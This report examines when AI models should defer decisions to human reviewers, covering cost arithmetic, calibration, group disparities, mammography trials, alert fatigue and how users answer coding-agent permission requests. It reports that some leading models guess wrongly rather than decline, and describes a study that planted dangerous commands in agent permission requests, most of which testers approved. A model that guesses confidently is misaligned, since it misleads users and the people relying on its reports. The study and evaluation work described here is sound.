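Bachar and colleagues report that deciding when to ask with a trained predictor instead of token probabilities reduced the cost from $74 to $51, compared with $127 for never asking. But their formula subtracts the cost of each error a reviewer catches, even though the total never included it. Adding up only the missed errors and the reviews gives about $130 for the predictor, $175 for token probabilities and $127 for never asking. The predictor still costs less than token probabilities, but neither costs less than never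 asking. A review in this experiment costs 64% as much as an error, so asking saves money only when the model is more than 64% likely to be wrong.

Asking the models to reason before answering made them more confident but did not make their confidence more accurate, so Bachar and colleagues left the reasoning step out of their main results. Stated confidence was still useful as one signal among several, since removing it raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%.

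Hate speech is a hard test for any of these signals because the right answer is uncertain. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets under several versions of the labelling task. Mistral Large 3's stated confidence in its hate speech labels averaged 84%, but its usual label changed between versions for 38% of the tweets. Lower confidence still helped identify the unstable labels, with an AUROC of 0.77. The AUROC was 0.91 for offensive language, where fewer labels changed.

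Part of the overconfidence comes from training on majority votes. If two annotators call a post hateful and a third calls it merely offensive, the model learns only that the post is hateful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared such a model with one that learned each annotator's judgements separately. On posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive that the models got wrong, average confidence was 71% for the majority-vote model and 50% for the other. Accuracy on boundary posts did not recover, but the lower confidence is still useful for deferral because a model that is wrong but unsure will pass the post on to an expert.

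### How often leading models guess

Some current models are far more likely than others to guess when they should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, argues that most benchmarks encourage overconfidence because they reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. The test subtracts a point for each wrong answer but none for declining to answer.

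The company also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered in part or declined.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

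A model can have a high rate and still answer most questions correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 50% and an overall score of 48, so out of 100 questions it must have answered about 65 correctly, 17 wrongly, and 17 only in part or not at all. Argon answered 48 correctly and about 2 wrongly, and it declined or partly answered the other 50. Opus's overall score is two points higher than Argon's.

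An operator with reviewers might still prefer Argon. At the illustrative platform's prices, an error costs 1 unit and a review costs 0.1. If a perfect expert took every question that a model didn't fully answer, 100 questions would cost about 7 units with Argon and about 19 with Opus. Opus would cost less if reviews were expensive enough, because about three times as many questions would go to the expert with Argon.

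Guessing doesn't fall steadily with newer models, either. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy, but the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is higher again. The rate can also change with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. An operator who upgrades a model or changes its settings therefore has to check its confidence again. Since AA-Omniscience tests factual recall, a model's rate there may be a poor predictor of its behaviour on insults.

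### Confident errors on unfamiliar posts

A model's confidence is least reliable on cases unlike those it learned from. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) estimated confidence from repeated answers and found a calibration error of 18 points on familiar types of question and 31 on unfamiliar ones. Extra calibration training reduced these errors to 10 and 18, which brought the error on unfamiliar questions down to about where it had been on familiar ones.

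A moderation classifier can be confidently wrong about abuse it hasn't seen before. Very few posts break the rules, so the classifier learns that a post with no recognisable sign of abuse is almost certainly harmless. If the only sign of abuse in a post is a new slur, the classifier may assign a 99% probability that the post is harmless, even though it has never seen the word.

Evasion makes this worse, because authors can see how the filter behaves before they choose what to post. Scammers can misspell words, put text inside an image or use a code that their readers understand. If a filter stops 99% of the versions a scammer might write, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and the scammer can then post that version thousands of times. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because even if 99% of the posts with a given score are harmless, a scammer can keep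 rewriting a harmful post until it gets that score.

Widening the range of posts sent to review helps only until authors adapt, because posts that the filter passes with high confidence still fall outside that range. User reports and unusual sharing patterns are more useful, since authors have less control over them than over a post's wording.

### Thresholds that help some groups more than others

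In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues examined how different groups of cases fare when a model answers only if it is confident. They used five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text, including online comments labelled for toxicity. In each, the model could rely on a misleading shortcut. On the X-rays, for example, it could identify fluid around the lung by looking for a chest tube, the usual treatment, and so miss untreated patients.

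Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases, but results for the group with the lowest accuracy ranged from slow improvement to decline. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell, and the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

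Suppose, for example, that a model judges 100 posts from one group and gets 40 wrong, mostly with high confidence. Deferring its low-confidence answers sends reviewers 40 posts it got right and 10 it got wrong. The model is wrong on 30 of the 50 posts it keeps, so its accuracy on them is 40%, down from 60% on the full set. If reviewers are perfect, errors for the group still fall from 40 to 30, but preventing each error takes five reviews. If reviewers are also worse on that group, as in Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with tweets in African-American English, deferral can leave the group worse off.

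Jones and colleagues compared each model with a reference that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions evenly across groups. The real models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. As a remedy, they tested group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It made accuracy similar across groups when the model answered every case, and answering fewer cases then improved accuracy for every group.

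Later work on toxic comments found the opposite. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on 160,000 comments and grouped the test comments by the identity they mentioned. After group DRO, the model's error rate rose as it deferred more, because its confidence no longer indicated whether it was correct. The results may differ because the two experiments applied group DRO differently, so an operator who uses it has to test deferral again afterwards.

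With standard training, Surana's model had a calibration error of only 1.3 points overall, but between 3.9 and 14.4 points on comments that mentioned particular groups. Deferring 30% of all comments cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. For comments mentioning women or men, the error rate fell almost to that of comments that mentioned no identity. For comments mentioning white people, it was still 11 points higher, down from 20 before deferral. There were only 276 of these comments, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the model's confidence was clearly too high on many of the errors for a threshold to catch them.

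Another attempted fix was to give more weight to rare groups in training. This improved the main measure, the ranking of harmless comments that mention an identity. But the share of harmless comments mentioning white people that got a toxicity score above 90% rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, which the main measure didn't show. A platform that removes posts above that score without review would delete all of these comments.

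Too many deferrals can also harm a group. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), rules based on confidence affect small groups disproportionately. A model has seen fewer examples from a small group and may be less confident about its members. If so, they wait longer for decisions, even if they are treated correctly in the end.

### Recalibration and its limits

Bad calibration is usually corrected using newly labelled examples. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides the model's raw scores by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence in every answer. When there are only two possible labels, this never changes how the answers rank by confidence, so it can correct the overconfident model described earlier but not the one whose confidence is constant.

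Surana tried temperature scaling on all three of his models, and the best value of T was 1 each time, which leaves the confidence scores unchanged. A single temperature can't fix a model that is well calibrated on most comments but overconfident on those that mention an identity. Separate corrections for each group could fix it, but each group would need its own labelled sample.

The platform also needs labels for the posts its model approved with 99% confidence, but under selective feedback it gets none.

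### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled cases to choose a confidence cut-off with a guaranteed limit on errors, however inaccurate the model's probabilities are. The operator first sets the limit, such as 1% of the cases the model keeps. For each possible cut-off, the operator measures the error rate among labelled cases above it, adds a margin for chance variation in the sample, and accepts the cut-off only if the total is within the limit.

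The margin can require a lot of labels. An operator who wants 95% certainty that the error rate above a cut-off is below 1% needs about 300 labelled cases above it with no mistakes, because a model with a true error rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of getting 300 answers in a row right. The operator needs more cases if they test several cut-offs.

Such a method can't improve the ranking. If a model gives every case the same confidence score and has a 2.9% error rate, no cut-off keeps errors within a 1% limit, so the model has to defer everything. The guarantee still holds, but experts have to review a million cases a day.

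A model could meet an error limit on average and still make many errors on one group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) therefore applies the limit, 10% in its experiments, to every group. According to its ethics statement, this doesn't equalise how often the model answers. To stay within the limit, the model will make fewer automatic decisions for groups on which it makes more errors, so those groups will wait longer.

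The guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. A new slur or a successful evasion breaks that assumption, and the calculation won't show this until someone collects new labels.

### Random audits of confident decisions

To find errors the model makes with high confidence, a platform has to select posts for review without regard to confidence. One way is a random audit, in which reviewers judge a random sample of the posts the model decided without human review. Meta already does something similar when it samples removed posts to estimate precision, but that sample would miss most new slurs and disguised scams because platforms usually leave them up.

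Suppose the hypothetical platform audits 1,000 posts a day from group A. The audit costs 100 units and finds about 10 errors, so it loses 90 units if its only purpose is to correct individual posts. It is useful because it can also reveal errors that the model makes with high confidence. If 5,000 of the group's 900,000 posts contain a new coded insult and the model approves them with 99% confidence, Chow's rule would send none of them to a reviewer. The audit would include five or six on an average day, with less than a 1% chance of including none.

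Audits are much slower to find rare problems. If only 100 posts a day contained the insult, the first would turn up after about nine days on average. An operator can shorten the wait by sampling more heavily from posts with large audiences, posts in small languages or posts from groups where past audits found errors. To estimate the overall error rate, the operator then has to weight each audited post by the inverse of its chance of selection.

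Reviewers' mistakes also limit how accurate an audit can be. If reviewers misjudge 1% of group A's posts, as assumed earlier, and their mistakes are independent of the model's, they will disagree with the model on about 20 of the 1,000 posts, and the model will be right in about half of those cases.

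## Whether experts are right on the cases sent to them

On a random sample of posts, the hypothetical platform's fallible reviewers would be right 98.2% of the time and the model 97.1%. The reviewers' average is a poor guide to when the model should ask, because nine tenths of the sample would come from group A, where reviewers are no better than the model. In group C, they are right only 65% of the time. An operator therefore has to measure reviewers' accuracy on the cases the model defers.

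### Who decides what the right answer is

To measure a reviewer's accuracy, an operator needs correct answers to compare with, and these are hardest to get for difficult posts. In Tonneau and colleagues' study of hateful tweets, annotators reached a kappa of 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. How often two annotators agree at that kappa depends on the mix of posts. If a tenth of the posts are hateful, chance agreement is 82% and actual agreement is 91%. If half are hateful, chance agreement is 50% and actual agreement is 75%. A queue of deferred posts is probably closer to the second mix.

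Some of these disagreements come from errors and others from reasonable differences over policy. A reviewer makes an error if they would change their answer after seeing what they missed, such as another image in a carousel. Two reviewers differ over policy if both have seen everything and know the rules but still disagree. In the Ecuadorian case, one reviewer may think the affectionate use of "cholo" is common enough to make the intent clear. Another may want some sign that the two users are friends. Training and better tools reduce errors, but a difference over policy remains until someone makes the rule more precise.

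Suppose all the reviewers' errors in group C are differences of this kind. On every post, 65% of reviewers would give one answer and 35% the other. The platform counts the majority's answer as right, so reviewers have a 35% error rate although nobody has been careless. A majority vote of three reviewers lowers the rate to 28%, which is 12 points better than the model. But three reviews cost 0.3 units, so the model should still keep these posts.

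Suppose instead that the review tool hides the rest of the thread, so every reviewer misjudges the same 35% of posts. Three reviewers will agree on the wrong answer for each of those posts. If the platform also uses the reviewers' answers as the correct ones, it will record no errors.

To judge whether experts are right, researchers often rely on a more experienced panel. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how radiologists use AI predictions about chest X-rays. Five chest specialists with at least ten years' experience estimated the probability of each condition for 324 patients, and the experiment counted a condition as present if their average estimate was above 50%. Medical records would not have been a better standard, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. Whether a patient gets a follow-up test also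 depends on what the first radiologist recommended, which is another case of selective feedback.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried other ways of setting the standard, such as a lower cut-off. Those that gave a yes-or-no answer agreed with the original on at least 88.9% of cases, so the choice of standard could change up to one answer in nine. The main findings stayed the same.

Faulty labels matter more as models improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested AI models on statements that annotators had written from Wikipedia and labelled true or false. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search agreed with 86.4% of the labels. When the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors by hand, 12 had wrong or ambiguous labels and 8 were real mistakes. If that proportion holds for the rest, Sol's real error rate is about 5% instead of 14%, although a sample of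 20 is consistent with a rate from about 3% to 9%. Faulty labels also affect any comparison of a model with people, including Meta's.

### Telling people that the model deferred

When a model defers a case, the platform can tell the reviewer that the model's confidence was low, show the model's prediction, do both or do neither. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared all four options in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*.

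Bondi and colleagues studied the task of judging whether a photograph from an automatic camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. On past images, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Deferring only 1% of images would have cut the monthly work from about 300 hours to at most 3. The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 deferred images, 20 under each condition. They chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half.

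| What participants saw | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|
| The image only | 58.4% |
| A note that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The two approximate figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

People who are right on 96% of ordinary images may therefore do little better than chance on those a model defers. The comparison is inexact because the earlier labels came from different people and the experiment used unusually difficult images. Even so, an operator who assumed reviewers would be 96% accurate on deferred images would greatly overestimate the value of asking them.

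The wording of the request could also determine whether asking is worthwhile. The model was right on 50% of these images, and people were more accurate by 8.4 percentage points without the note and 11.9 with it. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, as on the hypothetical platform, it is worthwhile only with the note. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, but did not measure how long people took.

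Showing the prediction did harm because people and the model found the same images difficult. Without seeing the prediction, participants were right on about 66% of the images the model had judged correctly and 50% of those it had judged wrongly. Seeing a correct prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points, because many participants already agreed with it. Their accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the prediction was wrong, because more of them could be led to change a correct answer. Participants were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure.

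These participants were not experts, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold in other settings. Two specialists who worked with Serengeti images also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but two people are too few to establish much. The experiment also mixed images with and without the note. In a real review queue, the model has deferred every case, so the note may lose its effect after the first few.

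Clinicians have responded less well to a similar message. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld predictions likely to mislead them. This undid part of the harm that inaccurate AI did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained missed significantly more conditions. They may have taken the abstention to mean that there was nothing to find.

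A platform could have the same problem if reviewers assume the model would have confidently flagged a real threat. Missing a threat may be ten times as bad as removing a harmless post, so an operator should test separately how a message affects each kind of mistake.

### Showing radiologists the model's prediction

The radiology experiment tested AI predictions as advice and did not limit people to deferred cases. Its 227 professional radiologists mostly worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They always saw the X-ray, and Agarwal and colleagues varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart.

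The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that uses only the X-ray. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' treatment decisions matched the specialists' standard in 73.2% of cases. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced the gap between their estimates and the standard by 4%.

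The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure, and the average combined these opposite effects. A model that defers is unsure by definition, so showing its prediction with a deferred case may do harm where the platform most needs the expert's own judgement.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how the radiologists combined the evidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

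log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

A radiologist who correctly combined their own assessment with the AI's evidence would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 for their own assessment (d), so they relied too little on the AI. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, and independent evidence from the AI multiplies the odds of the condition by four. The correct estimate is then 50%, but a radiologist with these weights would estimate about 30%.

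Giving the AI too little weight wastes information but still moves the estimate in the right direction. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, and the AI gives a 30% chance of disease. That is high for an average patient, so on its own it looks like a warning. But if the AI usually gives 60% for shadows of this kind, 30% should make the radiologist less worried. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the two as independent pointed in the wrong direction, and seeing the prediction made those assessments worse on average.

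Agarwal and colleagues then used the results to calculate who should decide each case. They found that either the AI or the radiologist should usually decide alone, and that the radiologist should rarely see the AI's prediction. A radiologist's reading cost about $10. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it cost far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction.

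This supports deferral over advice, at least for radiologists with no special training in using the AI. But Agarwal and colleagues calculated this for one condition at a time and did not run the resulting system. A newer AI would probably take a larger share of the cases. The benefit of clinical history may last longer, because the AI doesn't have that information.

### Which statements to automate, delegate or assist

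In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues did test the systems they recommended. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements as true or false, earning more for correct answers. They could search the web and saw GPT-4o's calibrated estimate of the chance that each statement was true. The researchers used the results to predict how well people would do under other arrangements, and in the second stage they tested five of these on 2,000 new participants.

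| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | | 73.3% |
| People decide everything | No AI estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | One of three AI estimates: low, middle or high | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | The exact AI estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | No AI estimate for the statement | 74.7% |
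| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The exact AI estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people worked better than giving them all to either one. When people decided every statement, advice from the AI raised their accuracy by more than three percentage points. When the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest, its advice to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The choice of which statements to defer mattered much more than what people were shown about them.

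When GPT-4o estimated a 50% chance that a statement was true, people were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI, although they could have matched it by copying its answer. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certain to be true than on those it rated at 50%.

People were too sure of themselves, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's estimate would have added only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own readings fairly well but trusted the AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do.

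Accurate advice can fail to improve people's judgement. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* reports a randomised experiment from 2023 in which a language model identified 90% of false political headlines. Seeing the model's verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but seeing human fact-checks did.

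The fact-checking experiment optimized only for accuracy and did not account for people's time. Accounting for it changes the conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best arrangement with GPT-4o sends people 45.5% of statements and is 2.3 points more accurate than the AI alone, so each review prevents about 0.05 errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the best arrangement sends people 13.9% of statements and is 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone, or about 0.03 errors prevented per review. Both figures are well below the 0.1 errors that a review must prevent to justify the time it takes on the hypothetical platform.

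The estimate for Sol combines the new model's answers with people's behaviour in 2024. It applies to members of the public checking facts from Wikipedia, but trained moderators who know a language or a local dispute may have a much larger advantage. Still, the estimate shows that a model can have good reason to be unsure about a case but little reason to ask the people available.

### One reader or two in breast screening

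The largest trial in this area concerns mammograms. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan, although the great majority show no cancer. Researchers first used old scans to estimate how much of this work AI could take over. Ridley reports in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* that a team led by Karin Dembrower at the Karolinska Institute simulated this with scans from over 7,000 women. In the simulation, radiologists could have left more than 60% of the scans unread without missing any of the cancers.

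The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a more cautious system on real patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

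In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, and the reduction in work came from dropping the second reading for most women. The trial therefore tested how to divide radiologists' attention and did not test unreviewed AI decisions.

| Result | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
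| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates and reports a 44% reduction in reading work, to an average of about 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2. The trial initially showed a smaller and less certain benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

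Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. The difference could be chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, so halving most of the reading did not cause a large rise in missed cancers.

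Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity rose mainly because radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so many of the extra cancers would have stayed hidden for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first possibility, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

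An interval cancer isn't always a radiologist's mistake, either. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69% of them, the radiologists saw nothing abnormal even in hindsight. If the share was similar in Sweden, radiologists could have spotted only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI.

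MASAI's results combine the effect of choosing who gets a second reader with the effect of advice, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD separated these effects. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading, but it adds a reader, so it doesn't save work as MASAI did.

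A platform could copy MASAI by assigning one reviewer to most deferred posts and two to a few risky ones. The trial provides much less support for approving posts that nobody has seen, because a radiologist read the mammograms of even the women with the lowest risk scores.

### Why old decisions can mislead

In a retrospective simulation like Dembrower's, researchers take decisions that experts have already made and count the mistakes that would have remained if an AI had handled some of the cases. This is cheap and puts no patient at risk, but it assumes that the experts would have made the same decisions if they had received only the remaining cases.

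Experts' past decisions may be a poor guide to how they will judge the cases sent to them, partly because the mix of cases changes. If an AI removes 60% of scans and none of them shows cancer, cancer becomes two and a half times as common among the rest. Radiologists who notice may call more women back, which would find more cancers and cause more false alarms. The change is far greater in content moderation, where harmful posts might go from fewer than one in a hundred to half of what a reviewer sees. Reviewers made their past decisions expecting most posts to be harmless.

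Experts' effort can also change. Bondi and colleagues' participants did better when they knew an image was difficult, and the fact-checkers worked less when the AI seemed certain. A simulation based on old decisions leaves out both effects, as well as any decline in performance over a long shift of hard cases.

The records may also be incomplete in ways that favour the old system. A cancer that two radiologists overlooked appears in the data only if a doctor diagnosed it later. If an AI flags that scan and the woman has no diagnosis on record, the simulation counts the flag as a false alarm. On a platform, the equivalent is a harmful post that nobody reported.

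The fact-checking experiment gives an idea of how large the error can be. Agarwal and colleagues used the accuracy of people without AI help to predict accuracy when people saw one of three AI estimates. The prediction was 61% for statements with the low estimate and 74% for those with the high estimate, while actual accuracy was 73% and 78%. Predictions based on the first stage, in which people had seen the AI's estimates, were 73% and 79%. Data on people's decisions can therefore predict accuracy under a new arrangement well if the people had similar information when they decided.

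A platform can get such data from its own queue by measuring e and q on the same posts. Before the model defers, it records the answer it would have given. The usual reviewer then decides the post under normal conditions, and an experienced panel later judges a random sample with the full context and without seeing either answer. To test whether seeing the model's prediction helps reviewers, the platform can show it to them on a randomly chosen half of the posts. If the panel splits evenly on a post, it should go to the people who write the policy, because another review won't settle it.

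## What happens to reviewers as requests pile up

Reviewers can become less accurate as requests pile up, though most deferral rules treat their accuracy as fixed. Reviewers get tired over a long shift. If nearly every request turns out to be harmless, they stop looking closely, which psychologists call habituation. They may also rely on the model's answer instead of forming their own, and over months they may lose skills they no longer practise. A night's sleep fixes only the tiredness, so an operator has to identify the cause before choosing a remedy.

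### Alerts that clinicians override

Hospital software has interrupted people with warnings for decades. For example, if a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, it shows an alert that the doctor can accept or override. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of such alerts in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, with rates from 55.4% to 95.7% in individual studies.

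An override can be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may know of an exception. O'Sullivan and colleagues found rates of inappropriate overrides from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of their studies measured what happened to patients. Override rates show that most alerts don't change decisions, but they don't measure how many dangers clinicians miss.

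Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to test two explanations for alert fatigue. If clinicians are overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they have more work or more alerts to sort through. If they are becoming desensitised, they should accept a new alert less often as the months pass.

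The records included almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each extra reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder, so two extra reminders roughly halved acceptance. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year had no measurable effect on acceptance, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over time.

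These results suggest that removing repetitive reminders would help more than giving clinicians fewer patients, although clinicians who receive more reminders may differ in other ways. Desensitisation can still happen in other settings. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

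Some hospitals have tried sending fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Stricter criteria cut the number of alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved. If the centre dropped only insignificant alerts, the clinically significant share rose from 8% to about a third. If hospitals don't reduce alerts, staff may do so themselves. According to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, frequent false alarms led some nurses to ignore alarms or turn them off.

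### Violations that are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner, so even a well-rested person can show the effect.

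Deferral reduces this problem by keeping most harmless posts out of the queue. But a queue full of violations may contain very few of a particular kind. Halevy and colleagues note that child abuse and trafficking are rarer on social networks than hate speech and nudity. A reviewer who removes insults all day may overlook a sign of trafficking.

The effect is probably strongest in random audits of posts the model approved. On the hypothetical platform, a daily audit of 1,000 posts from group A includes about 10 that the model got wrong. If all 10 are harmful posts that it left up and reviewers miss 3 of them, the model's measured error rate is 0.7% instead of 1%. Those misses add only 0.3 percentage points to the reviewers' error rate, so a team that is right on 99% of the audited posts could still miss nearly a third of the harmful ones.

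### Accuracy and speed over a shift

The clearest figures on fatigue come from radiology. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which the rate of correctly calling women back fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Misses therefore rose by more than half, from 22% to 34%.

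Moderators make decisions much faster than radiologists. At 100 posts an hour, the rate Tonneau and colleagues assume, a moderator has 36 seconds for each post. If the platform raises the quota to 150, this falls to 24 seconds, which may be enough for a naked photograph but not for a long argument in which the insult depends on an earlier reply. Reviewers also get quicker with practice, so a fast decision isn't always careless. An operator who records only the time per decision can't tell practice from carelessness, and also needs to measure accuracy at different points in the shift.

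### How users answer AI agents' requests

Newer evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. They are willing to say no to the agent, since they reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval.

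Approving 97% of requests would be reasonable if 97% were safe. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

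Ordinary users might do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and so had less to lose. The decline could also partly reflect differences between testers, since those who click fastest reach 50 requests soonest. But most testers missed the command even early in the session, before they had much reason to be tired, so habit or indifference explains these misses better than fatigue does.

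People seem to overestimate how careful they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they took more care when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

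Users approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's usage data from early 2026. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic's account, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing. Watching an agent takes less attention than approving each action, but the user has to notice a bad action in time to stop it.

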